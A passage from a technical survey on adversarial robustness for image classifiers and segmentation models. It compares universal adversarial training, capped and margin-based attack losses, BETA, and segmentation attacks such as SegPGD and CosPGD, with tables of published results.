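Sharing made a larger difference in segmenting the Cityscapes street scenes. The researchers measured clean performance as intersection-over-union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area. The undefended model scored 49.3%, and they chose settings that kept both defended models near 45%. Standard training could afford a limit of only $\varepsilon = 8$ at that cost, while shared training could afford 30. Here robustness is the size at which the attack succeeds on 95% of the pixels:

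| Attack | Undefended | Standard | Shared ($s=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| One perturbation per image | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Compared with standard training, shared training nearly doubles robustness against universal attacks and roughly halves it against attacks on single images. Mummadi and colleagues explain the drop by noting that a universal perturbation can add patterns to an unseen image but can't erase its edges, so shared training mainly teaches the model to resist added patterns. The targeted and per-image results come from few images (the universal attack used 16 test images), but the differences are large.

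A perturbation of size 111.7 can change a pixel by 44% of its full range, and the pattern of the target scene dominates the picture. For some CIFAR-10 models, the perturbation that succeeds hides the object so completely that a person couldn't recognise it either. Higher robustness figures beyond that point have little practical meaning.

### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues remove the repeated PGD steps. Their procedure, universal adversarial training, keeps one perturbation for all the images and carries it from each mini-batch to the next:

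```
delta = 0                                    # kept throughout training
for each mini-batch (x, y):
    update the weights to lower mean(cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y))
    g     = gradient of mean(cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y))
            with respect to delta
    delta = clip(delta + eps * sign(g), -eps, +eps)
```

The weight update uses only perturbed images, without the term for clean images that Mummadi and colleagues add. This alternating version needs two passes per mini-batch, one for the weights and one for the perturbation. PGD training with seven attack steps needs eight, which agrees with the fourfold difference in training time that Shafahi and colleagues report. A faster version computes both gradients in a single pass and updates the weights and the perturbation simultaneously, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

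Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a perturbation updated in this way could keep up with the changing weights. The step size helps because it equals the full limit $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel of the perturbation can go from +8 to −8 in two mini-batches. Shafahi and colleagues also tried plain gradient steps, and the resulting model was relatively vulnerable to universal attacks.

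They suggest a simple way to check the attacker's strength during training: plot accuracy just before and just after each update of the perturbation. The update visibly lowered accuracy with sign steps, but with plain gradient steps the two curves were indistinguishable, so the attacker was adding almost nothing.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared two defences, with $\varepsilon = 8$ in both training and testing. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs each image with a single step, and R-FGSM takes a random step first.

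| Training | Accuracy, universal attack | Accuracy, 20-step PGD on each image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| R-FGSM | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Universal training gives 5.7 points higher accuracy than PGD training under universal attacks, but much of this lead may come from higher accuracy on clean images. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) lists clean accuracies of 94.28% for universal training and 87.25% for PGD training at the same perturbation size. If those figures fit the models in the table, the universal attack lowers accuracy by about 1 point for the PGD model and about 2.5 for the universally trained model. The PGD model would then be slightly harder to fool with a universal perturbation, and universal training would come out ahead because it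 reduces clean accuracy less.

The 17.2% accuracy under per-image PGD is higher than one would expect from a model that never trained on per-image attacks, and it depends on how training updates the perturbation. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced the sign step with the Adam optimiser, the model still resisted universal attacks, but its accuracy under per-image PGD fell to 2.57%. As on Cityscapes, resistance to universal perturbations is weak evidence of resistance to perturbations made for one image.

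Universal training takes little enough computation that it was also practical on ImageNet. An ordinary AlexNet, an early image classifier, had 3.9% accuracy under a universal attack. Alternating universal training raised this to 42.0%, and the simultaneous version, which takes less computation, reached 28.3%.

These results can't be ranked against those of Mummadi and colleagues because the two groups used different networks and attacks, and one measured accuracy at a fixed perturbation size while the other measured the perturbation size needed to reach a fixed error rate. Shared training takes more computation, but its perturbations always suit the current weights. On CIFAR-10 it needs six passes per mini-batch (four for the attack, and one each for the perturbed and clean losses), compared with two for alternating universal training.

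### How much of the gain is due to the cap

Neither group trained the same defence with and without a cap, so none of these gains can be attributed to the cap. Mummadi and colleagues keep the cap while varying the group size, so the difference between $s = 1$ and $s = 64$ measures the effect of sharing a perturbation under a capped attack. Without the cap, sharing might help just as much, or it might help less if the attack concentrated on a few images in each group.

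The published training procedure of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't cap the loss. They introduce the capped loss to compute stronger universal attacks, and test its effect on those attacks. They use the plain loss in the training objective and both training algorithms, for the perturbation as well as the weights, and never state that training used the cap. If the paper is taken literally, the 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and the 42.0% on ImageNet come from a defence whose attacker maximised unbounded cross-entropy.

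Training against an uncapped attacker can therefore produce a robust model, even though all the images share one perturbation. This is probably because training keeps interrupting the attacker's concentration on a few images. If the perturbation causes very confident errors on some images, those images have the most influence on the next model update, which then reduces the errors. The attacker takes only one step before the model's weights change again, whereas an attack on a fixed model can keep raising the same few losses for hundreds of steps. The cap could therefore matter less here than in shared training, where the attacker takes four or five steps against fixed weights. No published comparison tests this explanation.

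### Later defences and their losses

Later work has mostly changed which inputs share a perturbation, or what the attacker optimises. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that a universal perturbation doesn't affect all classes equally, which leaves the trained model with uneven robustness. It extends universal adversarial training by keeping one perturbation per class, influenced only by images of that class, and reports better clean accuracy and better robustness to universal attacks on several data sets.

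CITRUS, the method of Xu and Singh, aims for robustness that one can prove. It rests on the observation that a universal perturbation has to fool at least two inputs. Any perturbation that fools both image $i$ and image $j$ is among those that fool $j$. To protect image $i$, CITRUS therefore computes a perturbation for each of the other images in the mini-batch, adds it to image $i$, and draws a small box around the result. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range that each logit can take anywhere in the box. With $\overline{z}_k$ for the top of a range and $\underline{z}_y$ for the bottom of the true class's range, the loss for one box is

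$$L_{IBP} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}\exp(\overline{z}_k-\underline{z}_y)\Big).$$

This is cross-entropy computed from the least favourable logits, and it has no upper limit. CITRUS adds up the losses for all the boxes around an image. Xu and Singh found that the largest of these losses was close to the sum, so a single box usually contributed most of it. The same kind of concentration can therefore appear in the training loss.

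In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) replace the attacker's cross-entropy. They noticed that targeted universal perturbations lower the entropy of a network's late layers, so that a few neurons account for most of the activity. Their attacker perturbs each image to lower this entropy, without using labels or computing a universal perturbation. They then train the model on a weighted mix of cross-entropy on the perturbed and clean images, as in shared training.

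Entropy in the last pooling layer of ResNet50, which has 2,048 neurons, is bounded between 0 and $\log 2048 \approx 7.6$. Clean images have an entropy of about 7.1, so the attacker can gain at most about 7.1 from one.

| Defence | Perturbation in training | Attacker's objective | Loss for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mummadi and colleagues | One per group | Cross-entropy capped at 1.61 | Cross-entropy, smoothed labels |
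| Shafahi and colleagues | One for all images | Cross-entropy, no cap | Cross-entropy |
| Xu and Singh | One per image, applied to the others | Classification loss on one image | Cross-entropy from worst-case logits |
| Sun and colleagues | One per image | Low entropy in a late layer | Cross-entropy |

In the last two defences, the attacker works on one image at a time, so there is no competition between images for a cap to correct. The results of these defences are therefore not evidence for or against capping.

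CITRUS has the strongest guarantees and the lowest clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8$, Xu and Singh measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proves that the prediction stays correct. They computed it for the worst universal perturbation on five images at a time and averaged the results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
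| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Universal, one perturbation per class | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS, with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |

Leaving out each image's own perturbation raises clean accuracy by almost 13 points and loses almost no certified accuracy. The verifier gives only a lower bound and can fail to prove robustness that a model has, so the near-zero figures for the other defences don't mean that universal attacks break them. CITRUS is the only useful choice in the table for someone who needs a proof, but it misclassifies more than a third of clean images. That is a large sacrifice for resisting attacks that universal training also withstood in tests.

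Democratic Training takes far less computation. It fine-tunes an existing model on at most 5% of the training data, in 19 minutes on average. Across seven networks, it cut the success rate of targeted universal attacks from 79.4% to 2.8% while lowering clean accuracy by about 2 points. With the same amount of data, ordinary untargeted PGD training left the success rate at 45.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and perturbed images, matched Democratic Training against the attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Sun and colleagues did not compare Democratic Training with shared or universal adversarial training.

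Against untargeted universal attacks, the success rate fell only from 90.7% to 30.0%, and on one network, VGG19, it was still 55.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the entropy signal, which didn't clearly separate untargeted perturbations from clean images. These figures come from perturbations computed on the original models. When the researchers recomputed targeted perturbations on six of the repaired models, the success rate averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% at its highest. They did not recompute untargeted perturbations, so 30.0% probably understates what an untargeted attacker with access to the repaired model could achieve.

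## Replacing the attacker's cross-entropy with a margin or logit loss

An attacker can also minimize the margin instead of maximizing cross-entropy. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. A negative margin always means a wrong prediction, whereas a high cross-entropy may not. If the loss stops changing once the margin reaches a chosen negative value, the attacker gains nothing by lowering the margin further on inputs the model already misclassifies.

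### The Carlini-Wagner hinge

Carlini and Wagner used losses of this kind in 2017 to look for the smallest perturbation that fools a model on one image. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, adapted the idea to universal perturbations. Let $c$ be the class that the model predicts for the unaltered image. The attacker minimises

$$\max\Big(\log p_c(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq c}\log p_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big) + \alpha\lVert\delta\rVert_p$$

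The last term keeps the perturbation small. The difference between the two log-probabilities equals that between the two logits, which is the margin if the original prediction was correct. Here $\kappa$ is the lead that a wrong class must reach before the loss goes flat, not a cap on cross-entropy. Hayes and Danezis set $\kappa = 0$ in all their experiments, so the loss for an image goes flat as soon as its prediction changes.

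The loss is called a hinge because its graph is a sloped line that meets a flat one. On the sloped part, its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for class $c$, −1 for the strongest rival and 0 for the rest, however confident the model is. The next table compares this gradient with that of cross-entropy, assuming one rival holds all the remaining probability. A weight of 1 corresponds to a gradient of length $\sqrt{2}$.

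| True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, cap 1.61 | Hinge, κ = 0 | Hinge, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge therefore also raises the weight of confident correct predictions, whereas a cap leaves it small. In the attack that starts with eight images at a true-class probability of 0.99 and two at 0.5, the two borderline images start with 93% of the weight under cross-entropy but only 20% under the hinge, which gives them no weight once the model misclassifies them. The hinge also avoids the rounding problem at large gaps if the attacker computes it from the logits.

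Using logits isn't enough without the flat part. Suppose again that option A fools two of ten images with extreme confidence and option B fools all ten mildly, with a single rival holding the remaining probability on every image. The attacker prefers the lower mean:

| Loss | Option A | Option B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, no clamp | −2.39 | −2.20 | A |
| Clamped at −10 | −0.24 | −2.20 | B |
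| Clamped at 0 | 1.76 | 0 | B |

Any clamp with $\kappa$ below about 19.8 reverses the choice in this example.

The hinge also has a weakness because it is bounded only on the side of wrong predictions. When $\kappa = 0$, reducing one image's margin from 20 to 15 lowers the total loss by 5 without causing an error, while fooling five images with margins of 0.9 lowers it by only 4.5. An attacker may therefore use a shared perturbation to reduce the margins of images it can't fool instead of fooling others. Cross-entropy gives almost no incentive to do this, since the loss at a margin of 15 is only about 0.0000003.

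Hayes and Danezis trained a network to generate perturbations from random numbers. When each pixel could change by at most 10, these perturbations caused more errors on validation images than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on all six models tested. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-101, for example, the error rates were 85.1% and 76.0%. When the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the older method did better on four of the six models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the hinge, because the two methods also build perturbations differently.

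### Clamped logits in universal attacks

Zhang and colleagues, who found that images act like background noise to a universal perturbation, blame cross-entropy for lower success rates because it involves the logits of all classes. Their simplest alternative for a targeted attack just raises the logit $z_t$ of the target class, without limit. To balance the images against each other, they then clamp the target's lead:

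$$L_{CL1} = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Once the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, the loss on that image stays constant. Minimising $L_{CL1}$ also lowers the highest non-target logit, which Zhang and colleagues considered a distraction from building strong features of the target class. Their second version, $L_{CL2}$, has the same formula but treats the highest non-target logit as a constant when computing the gradient, so the attack only raises $z_t$ and uses the other logit only to determine when to stop.

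Comparing $L_{CL2}$ with the plain target logit isolates the clamp, since both losses change the perturbation only through $z_t$. The table shows the share of images that each network classified as the target, "sea lion", averaged over five runs:

| Network | Target logit, no clamp | $L_{CL2}$ | $L_{CL1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.1% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
| GoogleNet | 56.9% | 58.4% | 57.9% |
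| VGG16 | 79.0% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| VGG19 | 73.1% | 72.3% | 75.5% |
| ResNet152 | 69.1% | 70.6% | 71.4% |

The clamp improved results on four of the five networks by 1.5 to 3.8 points. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 2.5 points, so only the gain on VGG16 clearly exceeds the noise. When any change of prediction counts as a success, the success rate on ResNet152 was 78.2% with cross-entropy, 80.1% with the plain target logit and 81.3% with $L_{CL2}$.

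For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues minimise the clamped margin itself:

$$L_{nt} = \max\Big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here they let the gradient flow through both logits, so that the attack can find a dominant wrong class by itself.

A clamp matters more when the attacker wants to fool the model on some images and leave the others alone. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, compute a universal perturbation that affects only chosen classes, which would make the attack harder to notice. On images from those classes they minimise a bounded logit loss,

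$$L_{BL} = \max\Big(z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i,\; 0\Big),$$

where $c$ is the originally predicted class. This is the hinge with $\kappa = 0$. On images from all other classes they add ordinary cross-entropy, which the attacker minimises to preserve the original predictions. They suspected that lowering a trained network's top logit is easier than raising it, so that an unbounded attack term would overwhelm the preserving term.

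They chose five classes in each data set and measured how far accuracy fell, in percentage points. An ideal attack would have a large drop on the chosen classes and none on the others:

| Loss on the chosen classes | CIFAR-10, chosen | CIFAR-10, others | CIFAR-100, chosen | CIFAR-100, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.4 | 48.5 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit of the predicted class, unbounded | 85.7 | 24.1 | 63.4 | 47.1 |
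| Bounded logit | 81.9 | 10.2 | 48.8 | 17.3 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with the bounded loss reduced the damage to the chosen classes by 2.5 points and the damage to the other classes by 38 points. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were 11.6 and 33 points. This is good evidence that an unbounded loss lets one group of images dominate a shared perturbation. A smaller weight on the cross-entropy term might have had some of the same effect, but the CD-UAP experiments varied the weights only with the bounded loss.

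Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, make the task harder by moving one source class into a chosen "sink" class. For images of the source class, they add two clamped terms:

$$L_t = \max\Big(z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i,\; 0\Big) + \max\Big(\max_{i\neq s} z_i - z_s,\; -D\Big)$$

The first term becomes zero when the model no longer predicts the original class $c$. The second stops falling when the sink class $s$ leads all others by $D$. Benz and colleagues clamp each image separately, partly to prevent any one image from dominating the gradient.

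In the ablation by Benz and colleagues, an attack with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 moved 85.9% of source images into the sink class, along with 49.3% of images from other classes. The second clamped term alone moved 87.6% of source images and 35.3% of the others. On ImageNet, it moved more of both than cross-entropy did, with 85.0% and 27.0% against 83.5% and 24.0%. They report that both clamped terms together worked best. They attribute the weaker results of cross-entropy to the missing clamp and to its effect on all the logits, but the ablation doesn't separate these two causes.

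Their test of different values of $D$ is more informative about the clamp. As they raised $D$, the share of source images moved into the sink class levelled off, while the share of other images moved there kept rising almost linearly. Beyond a certain lead, extra confidence therefore affected more of the other images without fooling many more of the source images.

### Conflicting results against cross-entropy

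When the attacker simply wants as many errors as possible on all classes, the evidence is mixed. CD-UAP includes this case as well. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, compared six untargeted losses under common training settings. Both groups limited the change to any pixel to 10 and measured the share of ImageNet predictions that changed:

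| Experiment | Network | Cross-entropy | Clamped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-UAP | VGG19 | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| CD-UAP | ResNet152 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| CD-UAP | Inception-V3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | VGG16 | 96.2% | 88.8% |
| Weng and colleagues | VGG19 | 94.7% | 88.7% |
| Weng and colleagues | ResNet50 | 91.8% | 87.3% |

The gap in the second experiment grew when Weng and colleagues computed the perturbations on COCO, a different photograph collection, where cross-entropy averaged 93.3% over the three networks and the margin loss averaged 77.5%. The gap nearly closed when they trained a generator network instead of optimising the perturbation directly (99.0% for cross-entropy and 97.9% for the margin loss on ImageNet). In their summary, they say the margin loss is consistently more successful in both untargeted and targeted attacks, but their figures support this only for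 targeted perturbations optimised directly, where the margin loss led by 78.1% to 76.6% on ImageNet and by 78.4% to 74.6% on COCO.

The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. With the same clamped margin and the same limit, Zhang and colleagues changed 95.0% of predictions on VGG19, 6 points more than Weng and colleagues. That difference is as large as the gap between the two losses. The level of the clamp could be responsible, but Weng and colleagues don't give its value in their list of training settings. The hinge's weakness on images with wide margins could also have made their attack less effective.

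The best loss tested for directly optimised perturbations was the cosine similarity between an image's logits before and after the perturbation, which is bounded between −1 and 1. The attacker minimises this loss and can lower it by at most 2 for any image. It changed 96.1% of predictions on average with ImageNet images and 95.6% with COCO images, compared with 94.2% and 93.3% for cross-entropy. In the generator experiments on ImageNet, however, cross-entropy did better than the cosine loss.

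All these attackers optimised their perturbations on undefended networks, where one pattern often overrides most images with little competition. Weng and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, but with perturbations computed on an undefended ResNet50. Their results therefore don't show which loss would work best in adversarial training.

### The wrong choice on a single input

Cross-entropy can also mislead an attacker who gives every image its own perturbation. The counterexample of Robey and colleagues becomes more striking as the number of classes grows. Suppose a model has 1,000 classes and the attacker can reach two outcomes. In the first, the true class has probability 0.0011, one other class has 0.0009 and the remaining 998 have 0.0010 each, so the prediction is still correct. In the second, the true class has 0.4999 and another class has 0.5001, so the prediction is wrong.

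| Outcome | Cross-entropy | Capped at 1.61 | Best rival's lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, correct | 6.81 | 1.61 | −0.095 |
| Narrow error | 0.69 | 0.69 | +0.0004 |

An attacker maximising cross-entropy chooses the harmless outcome because its loss is almost ten times that of the error. Capping the loss at 1.61 shrinks the difference but doesn't change the choice. Only a cap of about 0.69 or less would remove the preference, by making the two losses equal. The rival class's lead over the true class ranks the two outcomes correctly because it is positive only when the model is wrong.

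Robey and colleagues also give an example that lets the reader follow the attack itself. A linear classifier takes an input $(x_1, x_2)$ and outputs the logits $(-x_2,\, -x_1,\, x_1)$. The true class is the first. The input is $(0, -1)$, so the logits start at $(1, 0, 0)$, and the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8.

Cross-entropy is highest, at 0.97, for the perturbation $(0, 0.8)$. This lowers the true class's logit to 0.2, but both rivals' logits stay at 0 and the prediction remains correct. A diagonal perturbation of about $(0.57, 0.57)$ lowers the true logit only to 0.43, but raises one rival's logit to 0.57 and causes an error. Its cross-entropy is only 0.92. The diagonal perturbation also lowers the second rival's logit, which reduces the cross-entropy even though one rival above the true class is enough for an error.

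### BETA

Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the model different objectives. The attacker maximises the largest lead of any wrong class, and the model minimises cross-entropy on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta^\star)\big], \qquad \delta^\star \in \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \max_{j\neq y}\,\big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

They prove that if the largest possible lead is positive, $\delta^\star$ causes an error, and that otherwise no allowed perturbation does.

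The maximum over classes makes the objective uneven, since the strongest rival can change from one step to the next. BETA, short for "best targeted attack", avoids this by attacking every wrong class separately:

```
for each wrong class j:
    delta_j = random perturbation within the limits
    repeat T times:
        lead    = z_j(x + delta_j) - z_y(x + delta_j)
        delta_j = project(optimiser step that raises lead)
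best = the delta_j with the largest final lead
update the weights to lower cross_entropy(model(x + best), y)
```

The proof assumes exact maximisation. In practice, if BETA finds a positive lead, the error is real, but a negative result doesn't prove the image is safe. An earlier attack by Gowal and colleagues also tried each wrong class in turn. Robey and colleagues extended that attack's theory beyond linear models and used the idea for training.

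Their experiments give a rough idea of how many errors PGD misses on real networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and a limit of $\varepsilon = 8$. At its best checkpoint, the model had 45.91% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 43.64% under 10-step BETA, a difference of 227 of the 10,000 test images. Part of the gap may come from BETA's nine attempts per image. At the last checkpoint, PGD was slightly stronger.

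### BETA as a training method

The next table compares models trained with PGD, TRADES and BETA. The number of attack steps is in brackets. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest validation performance, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training. APGD is PGD with automatic step sizes.

| Training | Clean, best | Clean, last | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
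| PGD (10) | 83.71% | 83.21% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES (10) | 81.64% | 81.42% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA (5) | 87.02% | 86.67% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA (10) | 85.37% | 85.30% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA (20) | 82.11% | 81.72% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA with 10 steps is about as robust as PGD training and has 1.7 points higher clean accuracy. Its main advantage appears at the end of training. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy under PGD-40 falls by 6.5 points for the PGD-trained model and 0.2 for the BETA-trained model. BETA's advantage at the last checkpoint is 5.6 points under PGD-40 but only 1.5 under APGD. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the final PGD-trained model is more accurate under APGD than under PGD-40, even though APGD should be the stronger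 attack.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from attacking with the wrong surrogate loss. The learning curves fit this explanation. Robust test accuracy falls under PGD training after the learning rate is cut at epoch 100, but not under BETA training. Both methods train the model on cross-entropy, so the curves suggest that overconfident targets alone don't cause the decline. But the evidence comes from one architecture and one data set, and BETA uses far more computation per image than PGD, which could matter as much as the attacker's loss. Switching from PGD to BETA adds little robustness if training can be stopped at the best checkpoint.

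With ten classes and ten steps, BETA needs 90 attack passes for each weight update, compared with 10 for PGD. Including the update itself, that is about eight times the computation. With 1,000 classes, ten steps would take 9,990 attack passes. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA training takes significantly more resources than PGD or TRADES.

The computation matters less in evaluation, where the attack runs only once. On nine of the most robust public CIFAR-10 models, the accuracy under 30-step BETA was within 0.03 to 0.17 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times as fast. A targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps was equally strong or marginally stronger on all nine, so BETA's objective gave no measurable advantage over this existing attack.

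In his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey names a further limitation: BETA computes a perturbation for every wrong class and then discards all but one. The original work with his colleagues describes a smoother variant that trains on all of them. It weights the cross-entropy on each perturbed copy by

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\exp(\mu M_j)}{\sum_{k\neq y}\exp(\mu M_k)},$$

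where $M_j$ is the lead that class $j$ reached and $\mu$ controls how strongly the largest leads dominate. Two perturbations with equal leads then count equally, instead of one being dropped. The variant makes better use of the computed perturbations, but it still has to compute one for every wrong class.

BETA doesn't extend easily to a shared perturbation. Each image in a group may have a different best wrong class to target, and ten images with nine wrong classes each allow about 3.5 billion combinations. An attacker can instead minimise the average margin, using each image's highest-scoring wrong class at each step, as Zhang and colleagues do. The margin then needs a clamp, which BETA doesn't need because each image has its own perturbation.

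## Attacking many pixels at once in image segmentation

In semantic segmentation, giving each image its own perturbation doesn't remove the competition, because the model classifies every pixel separately. Croce and colleagues trained on crops of 473 by 473 pixels from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. An attacker has one perturbation with which to change 223,729 decisions, and usually maximises the sum of the losses over all pixels $a$:

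$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \sum_{a} L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big)$$

Here $f(x+\delta)_a$ stands for the logits at pixel $a$, and $y_a$ for its true class.

A perturbation made for one image is less constrained than a universal one. It can erase the edges in that image, and with three colour values per pixel it has 671,187 adjustable values. But changing one input pixel alters the predictions over a wide area around it, so a change that fools the model at one place may restore the correct prediction at another.

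PGD sums the gradients from all the pixels before taking the sign, so the uneven weights of cross-entropy matter here, as they do for a shared perturbation. A pixel that is already fooled, with a true-class probability of 0.01, has about 99 times the weight of one that is still classified correctly with a probability of 0.99.

In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss during attacks on an adversarially trained model and found that most of it came from pixels the model already misclassified. In an example from *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023), PGD changed the predicted labels across most of an image to a single class that was also present in the image, but left the region that really belonged to that class correctly labelled. Such attacks need many steps, and according to Matyasko and colleagues, early studies took their slow progress as a sign that segmentation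 models were inherently more robust than classifiers.

### SegPGD: weights that change during the attack

Gu and colleagues' attack, SegPGD, splits the pixels into those the model still classifies correctly, $P^T$, and those it already gets wrong, $P^F$. It weights their cross-entropy losses differently:

$$L_{SegPGD} = \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\sum_{a\in P^T} L_a + \lambda(t)\sum_{a\in P^F} L_a, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

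At step $t=1$ of $T$, the weight $\lambda$ on fooled pixels is zero. In a ten-step attack, $\lambda$ reaches 0.25 at the sixth step and 0.45 at the last, when the loss is almost ordinary cross-entropy.

Gu and colleagues found that leaving $\lambda$ at zero works less well. The attack then ignores fooled pixels, and later steps can return them to the correct class. Small constant values cause a similar problem once the attack has fooled most of the image. The one-step version does ignore fooled pixels, since no later step can undo the errors. On an undefended PSPNet network, it reduced the mean intersection-over-union (mIoU, the overlap score averaged over classes) to 30.8%, compared with 36.8% for one step on ordinary cross-entropy.

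The schedule only partly corrects the imbalance. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the factor for a fooled pixel is a third of that for a correct one, so a fooled pixel at 0.01 has 33 times the weight of a correct pixel at 0.99, instead of 99 times.

### CosPGD: weights from similarity to the label

SegPGD's weights jump when a prediction changes. At the first step, a pixel whose true-class probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49, with one rival holding the rest, goes from full weight to none. Agnihotri and colleagues replace this jump with a gradual change. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ and the one-hot label:

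$$L_{CosPGD} = \frac{p_y}{\lVert p\rVert_2}\,\big(-\log p_y\big)$$

For the same pixel, the factor falls only from 0.72 to 0.69. It approaches 1 when the prediction is confident and correct, and 0 when the prediction is confident and wrong. In 100 steps on DeepLabV3, another standard segmentation network, PGD lowered mIoU on Pascal VOC to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that the gradient's direction changed less from step to step under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD.

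The product of the similarity and the cross-entropy falls back to zero as $p_y$ approaches zero. With one rival class, it peaks at a true-class probability of about 0.4. An attack that differentiated through both factors would therefore pull a confidently misclassified pixel back towards that value, where it is still misclassified but only narrowly. Treating the similarity as a constant when computing the gradient avoids this.

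### Masked cross-entropy

Croce and colleagues return to the idea of ignoring fooled pixels completely. Their masked cross-entropy is

$$L_{MCE} = [\,\arg\max_j z_j = y\,]\;\big(-\log p_y\big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the model classifies the pixel correctly and 0 otherwise. The loss can't exceed $\log K$, the limit for any correct prediction. A cap at $\log K$ would keep a fooled pixel in the gradient until its probability fell below $1/K$, whereas the mask drops it as soon as the prediction is wrong.

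Croce and colleagues acknowledge, as Gu and colleagues did, that fooled pixels may revert and the attack may oscillate. The masked loss is also useless for judging progress, because it is zero, its lowest possible value, when the attack has fooled every pixel. Their optimiser, APGD, adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is rising, so they apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

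A second, balanced version of the loss is used to attack mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). A class's intersection-over-union is never higher than the accuracy on that class, because its denominator also includes the pixels wrongly assigned to the class. Lowering the average accuracy over classes therefore lowers an upper bound on mIoU. To lower this average, the balanced loss divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of training pixels of its class, which gives rare classes more influence.

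### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions are from each other by comparing both with their average. Between the prediction and a one-hot label, it simplifies to a function of the true-class probability alone:

$$L_{JS} = \log 2 + \tfrac12\Big[p_y\log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\Big]$$

It is 0 at $p_y=1$ and rises to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at $p_y=0$. Croce and colleagues derive its gradient with respect to the logits, which equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

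$$\tfrac12\,p_y\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_y}\Big).$$

This factor goes to zero as $p_y$ does, so a pixel misclassified with high confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even without a mask. A pixel that is only just misclassified keeps a large weight, which helps prevent it from being classified correctly again.

### Tsallis cross-entropy

Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses in which one number, $q$, determines which pixels get the most weight:

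$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

For $q$ below 1, the power $p_y^{1-q}$ lies between 0 and 1, so the loss lies between 0 and $1/(1-q)$. As $q$ approaches 1, $p_y^{1-q}$ approaches $1+(1-q)\log p_y$, so the loss approaches cross-entropy.

The weight follows from the derivative with respect to $p_y$:

$$\frac{dL_q}{dp_y} = -p_y^{-q} = p_y^{\,1-q}\Big(-\frac{1}{p_y}\Big)$$

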